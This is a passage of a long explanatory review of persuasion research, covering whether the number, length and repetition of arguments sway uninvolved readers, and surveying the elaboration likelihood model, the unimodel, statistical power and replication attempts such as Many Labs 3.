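O'Keefe also thinks the strong arguments were better by ordinary standards. Their evidence was more relevant, their sources had less to gain, and the benefits they promised were more desirable. These features all changed together, so the experiments cannot show which of them mattered. Petty and Cacioppo described the strong arguments as relying on statistics and data, and the weak ones as relying on quotations, personal opinions and examples. This difference in evidence alone is unlikely to explain why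 the strong arguments were more persuasive, because even careful readers tend to give a single example more weight than it deserves, as O'Keefe notes.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach* reports an attempt to check O'Keefe's impression against a standard that did not depend on persuasion. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, identified the type of reasoning in each of the nine strong and nine weak exam arguments and answered a set of critical questions about it. For the Duke argument, one question was whether anything else could explain the rise in grades. The judges decided that something could, since students might have stopped spending time on irrelevant subjects.

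The researchers classified each answer as favourable, unfavourable or neutral towards the argument. They also separated questions about whether the exam would have the claimed effect from questions about whether that effect was desirable. The table gives the average percentage of answers in each category.

| Answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, all questions | 89.7 | 71.4 |
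| Unfavourable, all questions | 3.1 | 25.3 |
| Favourable, on whether the effect would occur | 54.8 | 35.3 |
| Unfavourable, on whether the effect would occur | 3.0 | 14.6 |
| Favourable, on whether the effect is desirable | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| Unfavourable, on whether the effect is desirable | 0.0 | 10.7 |

Every difference was significant (p < .01) except the one in favourable answers about desirability. The strong arguments were therefore better by a standard other than their effect on readers, although this standard still relies on judges' opinions of what is plausible. The weak arguments were better than their label suggests, since over 70% of the answers about them were favourable. A student who skimmed nine of them could have come across several claims that sounded acceptable, which makes lenient reading a more plausible alternative to counting as an explanation.

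The judges found weaknesses that ordinary readers seem to miss. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz asked participants to rate the same kind of material. The strong and weak arguments differed in how welcome participants found the claimed effects, but not in how likely they found them. Both results can be true if the weak arguments had worse reasoning but participants did not notice.

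To test this directly, the Dutch researchers kept the benefits of an exam constant and weakened only the evidence that the exam would produce them. In the strong version of one argument, grades had risen by 34% at a university that introduced the exam. In the weak version, the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, which might equally explain the rise. In another pair, the evidence for higher starting salaries came from either two universities or a single hotel and catering school.

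The strong version persuaded the sixty students no more than the weak one did, even when the exam might apply to them. Of the 302 thoughts they listed, only two mentioned the flaws. With 15 students in each group, the experiment would detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups only about one time in four, so finding no effect on attitudes is weak evidence that there was none. The near absence of critical comments is stronger evidence that the students missed the flaws, since those who had noticed that tutorials could explain the grades would have had some reason to write it down.

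Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, also at Nijmegen, varied both how desirable the effects were and how strongly the arguments supported them (*Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*). Desirable effects made a text more persuasive, but better support did not. The students' level of involvement made no difference to either result.

That last finding is hard to reconcile with the usual account of the 1984 experiments. If uninvolved readers notice when a proposal promises something unpleasant, nine weak arguments should have put them off, at least to the extent that the arguments were weak because they promised unwelcome effects. Either the benefit of a long list was large enough to outweigh those effects, or Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students read less closely than the Dutch ones. If they missed the unwelcome effects, they cannot have been reading with much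 care, because judging whether an effect is welcome takes less effort than judging whether the evidence supports it.

### Noticing the number and noticing the length

The more-is-better rule can explain the results only if uninvolved students noticed roughly how many arguments they were reading. Asking them about the number after the message can show that they are able to judge it when asked, but not that they had thought about it beforehand or that it affected their opinion.

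The way researchers present a message can make its arguments easier or harder to count. In Soldat's version of the exam study, the nine arguments were on nine small pages, and the experimenter told students beforehand that there were nine. A student who read none of them properly would still have known the number.

Soldat's first study also produced a result that could be mistaken for an effect of the number of arguments. Students read the nine strong or nine weak arguments on red or blue paper. Those with blue paper were persuaded only by the strong arguments, while those with red paper were persuaded equally by both, which suggests that they overlooked quality. Soldat took red to be a positive signal that discouraged careful thought. The students with red paper may have been impressed by the number of arguments, but they may just as well have trusted the author, whom the experimenter had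 introduced as the head of the university committee considering the exams. The study cannot separate these explanations because everyone read nine arguments, whereas Petty and Cacioppo varied the number.

Thought listing can narrow the possibilities further. If nine strong arguments persuade readers by their content, those readers should list more favourable thoughts about the exams than readers of three. If readers are only counting the arguments, they can agree more without listing more favourable thoughts. But they are unlikely to write "there were nine reasons". O'Keefe notes that people do not ordinarily put these rules into words, so the evidence that they use them has to be indirect.

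A correlation between thoughts and attitudes is also weak evidence that a message persuaded people by changing their thoughts. In the Dutch experiment with sixty students, those who listed more positive thoughts relative to negative ones had more favourable attitudes (r = .59), even though the quality of the arguments had no detectable effect on either thoughts or attitudes. The correlation could have arisen because students who already liked the idea of an exam listed more positive thoughts and reported more favourable attitudes. To show that the message worked by changing people's thoughts, researchers need to find that people who read different messages had different thoughts.

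None of these measures deals with length. The Duke argument, as Soldat prints it, is about 110 words long. If the others are similar, nine arguments take roughly 1,000 words and three take about 330. At 240 words a minute, a student would need a little over four minutes to read nine arguments and less than a minute and a half to read three. The tuition experiment has the same problem on a smaller scale, since six arguments of similar length take twice as many words as three.

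The 1984 results therefore fit Wood and colleagues' length rule as well as they fit the more-is-better rule. Both rules predict that nine arguments will be more persuasive than three at low involvement, and that six will be more persuasive than three, whether the additional arguments are good or bad.

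## More words without more reasons

To find out whether length alone can persuade, Wood and colleagues kept the number of arguments at three and varied their length. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, roughly twice as many as the short ones, which averaged 83 words if strong and 71 if weak. Each student read one of the four versions, presented as an interview with the graduate student who argued against preserving the environment.

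### Three arguments at two lengths

At the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee, 120 of the 122 psychology students who signed up came to both sessions. In the first session, they had two minutes to list facts they believed about preservation and two more to list things they had done about it. Wood and colleagues added the two counts to measure knowledge. They put the 39 students with fewer than four items in a low-knowledge group, the 40 with more than six in a high-knowledge group, and the other 41 in between.

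One or two weeks later, the students read the interview and rated their opinion of preservation from 1 (very favourable) to 15 (very unfavourable). The average rose from 2.18 before the interview to 4.21 afterwards, so the students still favoured preservation, but less strongly. The table gives the later opinions, adjusted for the students' initial ones. Higher numbers mean more persuasion, and each cell is based on 8 to 14 students.

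| Knowledge | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

The long version was more persuasive by about a point and a half among the least-informed students (F = 6.73, p < .05), whether the arguments were weak or strong. Length made no reliable difference in the other two groups (F < 1). Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones among the best-informed students (F = 3.94, p < .05), but not among the least informed.

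The effect of length on the low-knowledge students is large, at about 0.8 of a standard deviation, but with roughly 20 students at each length, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 1.5. The evidence that length mattered more to these students than to the others is weaker. The interaction between length and knowledge was not significant (p < .17), and a narrower test for a steady decline across the three groups was marginal (p < .10).

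Wood and colleagues explained the result by the rule that length implies strength, but some of their other measurements fit that rule poorly. Length did not reliably change students' ratings of how strong, convincing, fair and carefully thought out the message was. The long version did make the speaker seem more expert (p = .05), though apparently not to the students it persuaded. After the strong message, low-knowledge students rated his expertise at 10.73 for the long version and 10.74 for the short one, while high-knowledge students gave 11.67 and 10.08. The groups were small, so this contrast may be due to chance. Still, if the least informed students were inferring strength from length, their ratings of the message's strength hardly showed it.

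These students recalled 2.49 of the three arguments on average, against 2.73 in the best-informed group, so they were not simply skimming and had little need to guess the number of reasons from the length. They probably lacked the background to judge the reasons, whereas the uninvolved students of 1984 could presumably have judged the exam arguments but had little motive to try. Lack of knowledge and lack of motive are hard to separate completely, because Wood and colleagues measured knowledge instead of assigning it, and in a pretest the students who could list more about the environment also tended to find the issue more involving (r = .51).

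The experiment shows that extra words can sway some readers without extra reasons. Researchers could separate this effect from counting arguments by comparing three messages: three short arguments, the same three at three times the length, and nine short arguments that match the second message in length. The second and third messages should be equally persuasive if readers respond only to length, but the third should be more persuasive if they count arguments.

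The extra words might still carry information. The long arguments in Wood's experiment contained more detail than the short ones, although both made essentially the same points and pretest readers rated them about equally strong. Someone who knows little about coal or farmland may learn something from a detail that an expert already knows.

### Repeating the same argument

Repetition adds words without adding reasons or details, but it can make a claim more believable. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to judge statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". A week later, the same people rated the statements they had seen before as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement feels familiar and is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

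*The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) tested repetition with the usual arguments for comprehensive exams. In the first experiment, 39 women at the University of California, Santa Barbara, read that either their own university or a distant one was considering the exams. They saw four strong or four weak arguments for six seconds each, mixed in with others, and then rated their agreement with those four and four new ones on a seven-point scale.

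Students with no stake agreed more with the arguments they had already seen (4.57 against 3.78, p < .001), whether the arguments were strong or weak. For students with a stake, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17, but not with weak ones (3.34 and 3.20). This resembles the pattern from 1984, with repetition in place of number. Yet students with no stake rated strong arguments 1.67 points higher than weak ones, a slightly wider gap than the 1.47 points among students with a stake, so it is doubtful that those with no stake were reading less carefully.

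A second experiment, with 52 students, gave similar results for repetition and clearer signs that a stake made people more discriminating. Moons and colleagues used it to estimate two influences separately. They assumed that a reader agrees with a strong argument either because they have thought about it or, failing that, because it simply feels right. A reader agrees with a weak argument only when they have not thought about it and it feels right. With C for the influence of careful thought and A for the automatic influence, this gives two equations:

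share of strong arguments accepted = C + A(1 − C)

share of weak arguments accepted = A(1 − C)

C is the share of strong arguments accepted minus the share of weak arguments accepted, and A is the share of weak arguments accepted divided by 1 − C. Someone who accepts 60% of strong arguments and 40% of weak ones would have a C of 0.2 and an A of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

Having a stake raised C from 0.16 to 0.32, and repetition raised A, the automatic influence, from 0.56 to 0.67. Neither reliably changed the other measure. Only the 0.11 increase in A is evidence about repetition, because A was already 0.56 for arguments that students had never seen. A therefore cannot reflect familiarity alone, and would also include a general willingness to say yes, or some prior liking for exams.

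In the third experiment, 83 students said whether they agreed or disagreed with each of 60 arguments, then went through them all again a minute later. The second time, half gave their opinion afresh and half tried to recall their first answer. Students without a stake answered "agree" for 28% of the arguments they had originally rejected, compared with 17% among students with a stake. Moons and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, whose effect was limited by careful thought among students with a stake. But students without a stake also switched from "agree" to "disagree" on about 22% of the arguments they had accepted. Every argument appeared twice, so there was no unrepeated set to show how much of the switching was plain inconsistency.

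A reader who counts arguments judges the whole proposal by the number of separate reasons for it, whereas familiarity makes a single statement more acceptable. Moons and colleagues measured agreement with each argument separately, so their results do not show that repetition made students favour the exams themselves. Hearing a reason twice would also not raise a reader's count, unless they failed to notice that it was the same one.

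Familiarity might still contribute to the effect of a long list. Moons and colleagues describe work by Begg, Armour and Kerr in which people rated a claim about the length of the Statue of Liberty's arm as truer if they had merely seen the phrase "Statue of Liberty" earlier. Nine different arguments for exams mention exams many times, so the later ones may feel familiar even on first reading. Showing some readers three arguments three times each, and others nine different ones, would help measure how much of the benefit comes from this familiarity.

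### A reason with no information in it

People sometimes cite a field experiment at a photocopier as proof that any reason will persuade someone to grant a request. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 adults about to use the copier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. A stranger with 5 or 20 pages asked to go first and either gave no reason, said "because I'm in a rush", or said "because I have to make copies", which added no information. The favour counted as small if the stranger had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the stranger had more.

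| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small favours, in which a request plus a reason leads to a yes, but consider the reason itself when the favour demands more of them. This is close to the claim in the elaboration likelihood model that people respond to surface features when little is at stake. But the experiment compared one reason with none, so we cannot infer from it whether a ninth reason helps. It also measured whether people did a favour, which they may do out of politeness without believing anything new.

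In the famous result, 14 of 15 people agreed after the empty reason and 9 of 15 agreed without one, a difference of five people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculated that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14. With small and large favours combined, the empty reason added 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The contrast between small and large favours is 33 points with a standard error of 19, which is too imprecise to establish that the empty reason works for small favours but not large ones.

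Valerie Folkes reported four further studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), three of them at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer complied when the stranger gave a reason within their own control ("because I don't want to wait") than when they gave one outside it ("because I feel really sick"). The next two, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Folkes objected that people evidently do pay attention to what the reason is, even for a request this trivial.

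The objection is valid but limited, because "I don't want to wait" is a bad reason, while "I have to make copies" is an empty one. People could notice that a reason is rude and still overlook that another is empty. Folkes's study was also a partial replication, with different wording and conditions. Langer and colleagues replied that they had only ever claimed that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". Gelman accepts this as a fair account of the 1978 paper but points out that this claim is much weaker than the popular lesson that the word "because" persuades by itself.

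Later evidence for that lesson is limited. *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) tested text messages that reminded young people to wear an activity monitor, with or without a reason such as "because your participation is precious". According to a summary by the consultancy Irrational Labs, giving a reason made no reliable difference to how long they wore it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested a closer parallel to the empty reason, AI explanations written for a different case. These seemed to raise people's confidence (p = .051) but did not make them more accurate.

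### One route instead of two

All these experiments contrast the content of a message with something easier to notice, such as its length or familiarity. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that it matters how easy information is to notice, but not whether it belongs to the message's content. In their theory, the unimodel, people always persuade themselves in the same way, by combining a piece of evidence with a belief about what such evidence implies. Someone who believes that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, and learns that freon damages it, will conclude that freon should be banned. Someone who believes that experts are right, and learns that an expert opposes freon, will reach the same conclusion by the same kind of reasoning.

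The more-is-better rule fits this scheme as a belief about what a piece of evidence implies. A count of nine arguments is then evidence in the same sense as the study from Duke University, though possibly worse evidence. Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the painkiller Tylenol. One caplet may contain more of the drug than one tablet, but at equal doses the form makes no difference.

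They contend that the classic experiments paired easy cues with harder arguments. They examined 13 influential studies from the two rival traditions and judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in every one. In most, the cue also came first. Students might read one line about the speaker's credentials and then eight developed arguments. Those with little at stake would take in the first line and neglect the rest, so they would seem to rely on cues when they were only relying on whatever was short and early.

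Their list includes the 1984 study, where the cue is the number of arguments. The complaint about difficulty applies to that study, since it is easier to see that a list is long than to assess what is in it, but the complaint about order does not, because readers discover the number as they go through the arguments. Wood's low-knowledge students also fit the theory. Kruglanski and Thompson distinguish having enough attention to spare from having the background beliefs needed to treat a statement as evidence. The students could remember the arguments but had few beliefs to connect them to.

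To test the theory, the researchers made the cue harder to process. Students at the University of Maryland read a full-page CV of a Mr Whittaker and then his letter, which gave six arguments for comprehensive exams. The CV presented him either as an expert on university curricula or as a specialist in physical education for schoolchildren. On a scale from −4 to 4, involved students rated the exams at 0.22 when he was an expert on curricula and −0.95 when he was not (p < .05). Uninvolved students, who had relied on expertise in the earlier research, showed no reliable difference (−0.54 with the expert and −0.01 with the non-expert).

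In a later experiment, some students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. These distracted students still liked the exams better when Whittaker was an expert, provided that only two sentences described him. When the description filled a page, they liked the exams better if he was not an expert (0.65 against −0.43). Difficulty alone does not explain this reversal, because distraction should only have made the two versions of Whittaker harder to tell apart.

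Their last experiment removed the cue. Each of 174 students read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, and the researchers varied the quality of each set separately. The table shows the students' average attitude to the exams.

| Student's stake | Brief set weak | Brief set strong | Long set weak | Long set strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.93 | 2.20 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| High | 1.12 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 1.94 |

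The brief opening arguments swayed only the students with little at stake, as a cue is supposed to. This is the best evidence for the theory, because both sets were plainly arguments. It also suggests that uninvolved readers respond to quality when they can judge it quickly. Perhaps the students of 1984 weighed the first argument or two and only noticed that there were more.

### The case for keeping two routes

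Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model can answer much of this from positions they already held. Kruglanski and Thompson define a cue as information from outside the message's arguments, such as facts about the speaker, whereas Petty and Cacioppo define it by how it works on a particular reader. Petty and Briñol, in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, restate this second principle for features of the source, the message, the recipient and the situation. On that view, involved students who studied a page of Whittaker's credentials were examining relevant information, so the credentials' influence on them is unsurprising. The number of arguments is awkward for Kruglanski and Thompson's definition because it is a feature of the message itself.

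Another possible answer is that the credentials affected how students read the letter, which mixed strong and weak arguments and so was open to interpretation. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this with thought listing. Students' thoughts about the six arguments did not account for the effect of expertise, but their thoughts about the exams in general and new arguments of their own did. Kruglanski and Thompson took this as evidence against the two-route account. But Petty and Cacioppo's description of elaboration includes thoughts that go beyond the text, so the finding fits their model better than Kruglanski and Thompson allow.

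The conflicting results that prompted the elaboration likelihood model also support the idea that persuasion works through several processes. According to *Persuasion*, an overview of the field, early researchers had assumed that each variable worked in only one way. These conflicting results count less against the unimodel, which can explain them by differences in motivation, ability and the difficulty of the evidence.

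Both sides therefore expect careless readers to use whatever evidence is easy to process and careful readers to use more of what is available. They disagree about whether the kind of evidence still matters when difficulty, prominence and relevance to the reader are equal. Few experiments have matched all three. Relevance is the hardest to match, because most careful readers will think the content of nine arguments bears on a proposal more than their number does.

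An experiment could start by varying how easy it is to see the number of arguments. Some readers would get nine weak reasons under a headline stating the number, and others would get the same nine in continuous prose. Two more groups would get three reasons in the same two formats. If the number is ordinary evidence, as the unimodel holds, the prose format should remove its effect on uninvolved readers, while involved readers should still notice it and give it some weight. The elaboration likelihood model also predicts that uninvolved readers will miss the number in prose, but it predicts that the weak reasons will put involved readers off in either format. Even if they did, the result would not be conclusive, since a unimodel theorist could say that involved readers had noticed the number and judged it less relevant than the flaws in the reasons.

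How long the opinions last may be more informative. Petty and Cacioppo expect an opinion based on a cue to fade sooner than one based on arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson expect durability to depend on how much people thought, whatever they thought about. They point out that an earlier experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker paired strong arguments with a prestigious source and weak arguments with an undistinguished one, so it could not show whether the arguments or the source made the opinions last. Researchers could instead ask one group to think at length about how many reasons a committee had found, without seeing any of them, and ask another to spend the same time thinking about a few of the reasons. If both groups began with equally favourable opinions and held them equally well two weeks later, the case for a separate peripheral route would be much weaker.

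## Replications and null results

Both sides of the dispute over one route or two assume that uninvolved readers respond to the number of arguments, but few researchers have repeated the experiments that showed this. Writers often hear that they should give motivated readers strong arguments and less motivated readers many arguments, whatever their quality. According to Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, the classic study behind this advice "has hardly been replicated". In June 2026 Jos Hornikx of Radboud University and Hans Hoeken of Utrecht University began a three-year project to repeat these experiments.

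Hornikx and Hoeken plan two exact and two approximate replications, followed by a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The project runs until June 2029. The university's description lists no results so far and no preregistration (an analysis plan that researchers file before collecting data).

Replications are scarce only for the effect of the number of arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* cites studies that used Petty and Cacioppo's materials to test whether involved readers prefer strong arguments to weak ones, and describes the tests as successful. The pretest partly guarantees that result, so these studies do little to support the claim about uninvolved readers.

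### Nine moderate arguments in 1987

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, published in *Psychological Reports* in 1987, was a fairly direct test. Students with either a high or a low stake in an issue read three or nine arguments about it. The number of arguments had no significant effect on any measure, alone or in interaction with involvement. The only significant result was that the involvement manipulation, a vote on the students' own final exam questions, had worked.

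The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, which makes the experiment quite a good test of whether readers respond to the number of arguments, but a poor test of how careful readers respond to strong or weak ones. In the illustrative formula from earlier, moderate arguments have a quality of zero, so thinking about them has no effect on agreement and only their number matters. Going from three arguments to nine then adds 2.7 points for a reader who barely elaborates and 0.3 for a careful one. If uninvolved readers follow the more-is-better rule, the 1987 students with a low stake should have agreed more after nine arguments than after three.

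The researchers suggested that mentioning a final exam question may have made all the students more diligent. In that case the experiment had no careless readers, and careful readers had little reason to be swayed by additional middling arguments. The check on involvement succeeded, but it shows only that one group felt more involved than the other, and both could still have been reading closely.

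The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. Like Petty and Cacioppo's condition that readers count arguments when no other cue is salient, it protects the rule by narrowing when the rule applies. Reading times or recall scores could have supported it. The case for general diligence would be much stronger if the low-stake students had read as slowly and remembered as much as the high-stake ones.

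A small sample would also make the null result less surprising. The abstract gives no sample size, so the best way to judge the result is to calculate which effects experiments of different sizes could have detected.

### What a small experiment can miss

A study could use the design of the first 1984 experiment, with two levels each of involvement, argument quality and number of arguments, and put 20 readers in each of the eight groups, about as many as Chaiken had. The researchers might use the usual two-sided 5% test and want 80% power, meaning they would detect a real effect four times in five.

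To find out whether number matters to uninvolved readers, they compare the 40 who read nine arguments with the 40 who read three, combining strong and weak messages. Measured in standard deviations, the calculation is:

standard error = √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.224

smallest effect they can reliably detect = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.224 ≈ 0.63

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For the estimate to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

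It is harder to show that number matters more to uninvolved readers than to involved ones, because the researchers have to subtract one difference from another, and all four averages contribute error. The standard error rises to √(4/40), or about 0.316, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.89. The smallest detectable difference is also 0.89 for the comparison that best identifies a cue, nine weak arguments against three weak arguments among uninvolved readers, because it uses only 20 people on each side.

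| Readers per group | Total readers | Effect of number on uninvolved readers | Difference from its effect on involved readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 125 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 250 | 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

An effect of 0.63 standard deviations would be large for a cue that readers barely notice. Chaiken's uninvolved students showed an effect of about 0.25. If that is the true size, an experiment with 160 readers would detect it only about one time in five. Researchers would need around 1,000 readers to have a good chance of detecting it, and 2,000 to detect a difference of the same size between involved and uninvolved readers.

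Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 160 readers, the estimate for uninvolved readers has to reach 0.44 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.25, the estimates that show a significant benefit will average about 0.56, more than twice the true effect. A journal that mostly prints significant results would therefore give its readers an inflated impression of the effect, even if every researcher had worked honestly.

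The 1987 experiment had four groups instead of eight. If each group had 20 students, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on uninvolved students would extend about 0.62 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with a substantial benefit from nine arguments. With 100 students in each group, the interval would extend less than 0.3 standard deviations on either side. An estimate of zero would then be strong evidence against the larger effects, though an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation would still be possible.

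### Adding weak arguments, nine years later

Friedrich and colleagues (1996), in *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, again used the proposal for senior comprehensive exams and independently varied involvement, the number of strong arguments and the number of weak arguments. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether weak arguments dilute strong ones for involved readers, though both the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model suggest they can.

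In 1996, Friedrich and colleagues found clear evidence that weak arguments suppress attitude change. The thoughts that participants listed suggested that they had combined their favourable and unfavourable reactions into an overall judgement. The 1984 tuition experiment had left open whether weak arguments reduce persuasion or just fail to add to it. The 1996 result supports the first explanation and makes it less likely that careful readers simply skip weak points.

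Weak arguments could do this harm whether readers add up the merits of the arguments or average them, but only with averaging does the harm shrink as the number of strong arguments grows. Suppose again that each strong argument is worth +1 and each weak one −1. If readers add, three weak arguments lower the total by three whether they accompany three strong arguments or nine. If readers average, three weak arguments lower the score from 1 to 0 in the short list, but only from 1 to 0.5 in the long one. Researchers can tell the two apart by varying the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately, as Friedrich and colleagues did.

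For uninvolved readers, the more-is-better rule predicts the opposite of suppression, because each weak argument should add to the count and so increase agreement. The abstract of the 1996 article reports no such benefit. It describes suppression as a prediction about highly involved readers, and confirming that prediction would not show how readers who count arguments respond. Friedrich's experiment is therefore a useful test of the 1984 pattern among involved readers, but it is not a replication of the result for uninvolved readers, which made the study famous.

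### Stiff's thirty-one estimates

Pooling many studies can make up for their small samples if they measure the same thing. In a 1986 meta-analysis covering about 4,700 people, Stiff found that the effect of supporting information rose across three levels of involvement, from an average correlation of .12 to .30.

The pool provides less evidence about the number of arguments than its size suggests, because only ten of its 31 estimates come from the five publications that Stiff lists as varying that number. The rest concern changes such as added evidence or better arguments, which improve a message without necessarily adding to the number of arguments.

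Stiff also had to estimate how involved most participants had been, because few of the original researchers had varied involvement. Five doctoral students in communication rated each topic, taking into account the year of the study. Stiff moved the jury experiments by Calder and colleagues to the high-involvement group despite the ratings. Those experiments account for 794 of the 1,387 people in the group, so the highest of the three averages depends heavily on that decision.

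The evidence for a steady rise is weaker between low and moderate involvement. Estimated from the group sizes, the difference between those two averages is only about 1.6 standard errors, compared with more than three between moderate and high involvement. The results are consistent with a steady rise, but also with involvement making little difference until it is high.

Stiff's appendix includes two estimates from the 1984 article, .55 and .06, each based on 83 people. He does not say what they represent, but they are probably the effects of argument quality on involved and uninvolved students. The number of arguments could hardly have produced a correlation of .55 among involved students, because extra strong arguments should have raised their agreement and extra weak ones lowered it. If this reading is right, the meta-analysis includes the 1984 study but omits its finding about the number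 of arguments, and the first experiment had about 21 students in each group, almost exactly the size in the power calculation above.

Stiff also tested whether the benefit of supporting information levels off, comparing a straight-line relationship with one in which a moderate amount of support is as persuasive as a large amount. The average correlation was .20 for the straight-line relationship, based on all 31 estimates, and .21 for the one that levels off, based on only five. These correlations are too close to show which relationship is right.

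The search covered only published articles and book chapters because Stiff could not obtain unpublished dissertations and conference papers. Small studies that found no effect are more likely to stay unpublished, so all three averages may be somewhat too high.

Stiff meant the analysis as a challenge to the elaboration likelihood model. He took the model to mean that people attend either to the message or to peripheral cues, and preferred a theory by Daniel Kahneman in which people can do both until the main task uses up their attention. On this view, uninvolved people put little effort into either, and cues have the most influence at moderate involvement. The correlations for source credibility followed that pattern, at .12, .24 and .05, but they came from only five, three and two estimates, and Stiff had excluded a study in which credibility had a negative effect.

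Defenders of the model replied that it had never ruled out people attending to several things at once, and that the source results were too few and not statistically significant. They also objected that some of the message features in the pool could persuade people by either route. This objection matters most for the number of arguments, because the small correlation at low involvement could come from people counting the arguments, from people reading them lightly and being partly convinced, or both. Pooling more studies of the same kind would not separate these explanations.

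### Many Labs 3 and the enjoyment of thinking

The largest replications of work on the elaboration likelihood model varied the quality of arguments but not their number. They repeated a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who enjoy thinking should examine a message more closely, so the quality of its arguments should matter more to them.

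Cacioppo, Petty and Morris selected students who scored in the top or bottom third on a questionnaire measuring need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking. They gave the students strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams at the students' university. The students rated the strong arguments as much more compelling, and the difference was wider among high scorers.

In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. It was one of ten studies they ran together, mainly to find out whether results change over a semester. They dropped about 200 students who, because of a technical fault, had read about exams at another university, leaving 2,365 students.

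Strong arguments again did better than weak ones (F = 79.9, p < .001), but the effect was far smaller, at about 0.37 standard deviations compared with about 2.4 in 1983. It accounted for 3.3% of the variation in ratings, down from 59%. Need for cognition made no detectable difference to the size of the effect (F = 0.13, p = .72).

The argument-quality effect also shows how easily small experiments can miss real effects. Ebersole and colleagues had usable data from an average of about 118 students per site, and the effect was significant at only nine of the 20 sites. A researcher with data from only one of the other 11 sites might have concluded that argument quality does not matter.

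Ebersole and colleagues considered several reasons why the interaction with need for cognition might have disappeared. To save time, they had measured it with six questions instead of the original 34, which lowered the scale's reliability from .87 to .67. Less reliable measurement weakens an observed effect, but this drop was too small to explain the missing interaction. If the 1983 interaction accounted for 17% of the variation, the lower reliability should have reduced that to about 13%, which would be easy to detect with 2,365 people. Comparing only the top and bottom thirds of scorers, as in 1983, did not produce the interaction either (p = .29).

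They also asked whether the effect of argument quality was too small for need for cognition to modify. If so, sites with a larger quality effect should have shown a larger interaction, but the correlation was, if anything, negative (r = −.39, p = .087). The check was sensible, but with 20 sites and noisy estimates at each, it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Another possibility is that exams at their own university interested all the students, so even those who dislike thinking read closely. This is similar to the explanation for the 1987 result, but here there is some evidence against it. If all the students had read closely, strong arguments should have had a large advantage over weak ones, but the advantage was modest. The explanation could still be right only if the "strong" and "weak" arguments no longer seemed very different to students in 2014.

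Petty and Cacioppo responded that choices in the method had weakened the test. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then compared a revised procedure with the one from Many Labs 3 and found the original pattern only with the revised procedure. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison in nine places with 1,219 people.

The interaction reappeared under the revised procedure (p < .001), but it was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated. The table converts each result to the share of variation in people's responses explained by the interaction between argument quality and need for cognition.

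| Experiment | People | Share of variation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1983 | about 114 | 17% | 6% to 29% |
| Many Labs 3, 2016 | 2,365 | 0.005% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Revised procedure, 2017 | 1,219, across both procedures | 2.4% | 0.6% to 5.3% |

It remains uncertain whether the revision made the difference. The intervals for Many Labs 3 and the revised procedure do not overlap, but when Ebersole and colleagues ran the two procedures side by side in 2017, the revised one was not reliably better (p = .135). They still recommended it for future work, with large samples. Researchers need a little over 300 people drawn from the full range of the questionnaire to detect an interaction of 2.4% with 80% power. With 114 such people, they would detect it about 40% of the time.

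Lists of replications can be misleading because they omit studies. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one replication of the 1983 study and classes it as "mixed". It leaves out both of the 2017 experiments, one of which is the best evidence that the interaction exists. Researchers appear to have hardly replicated the 1984 study, but some attempts may be unpublished or may have gone unnoticed.

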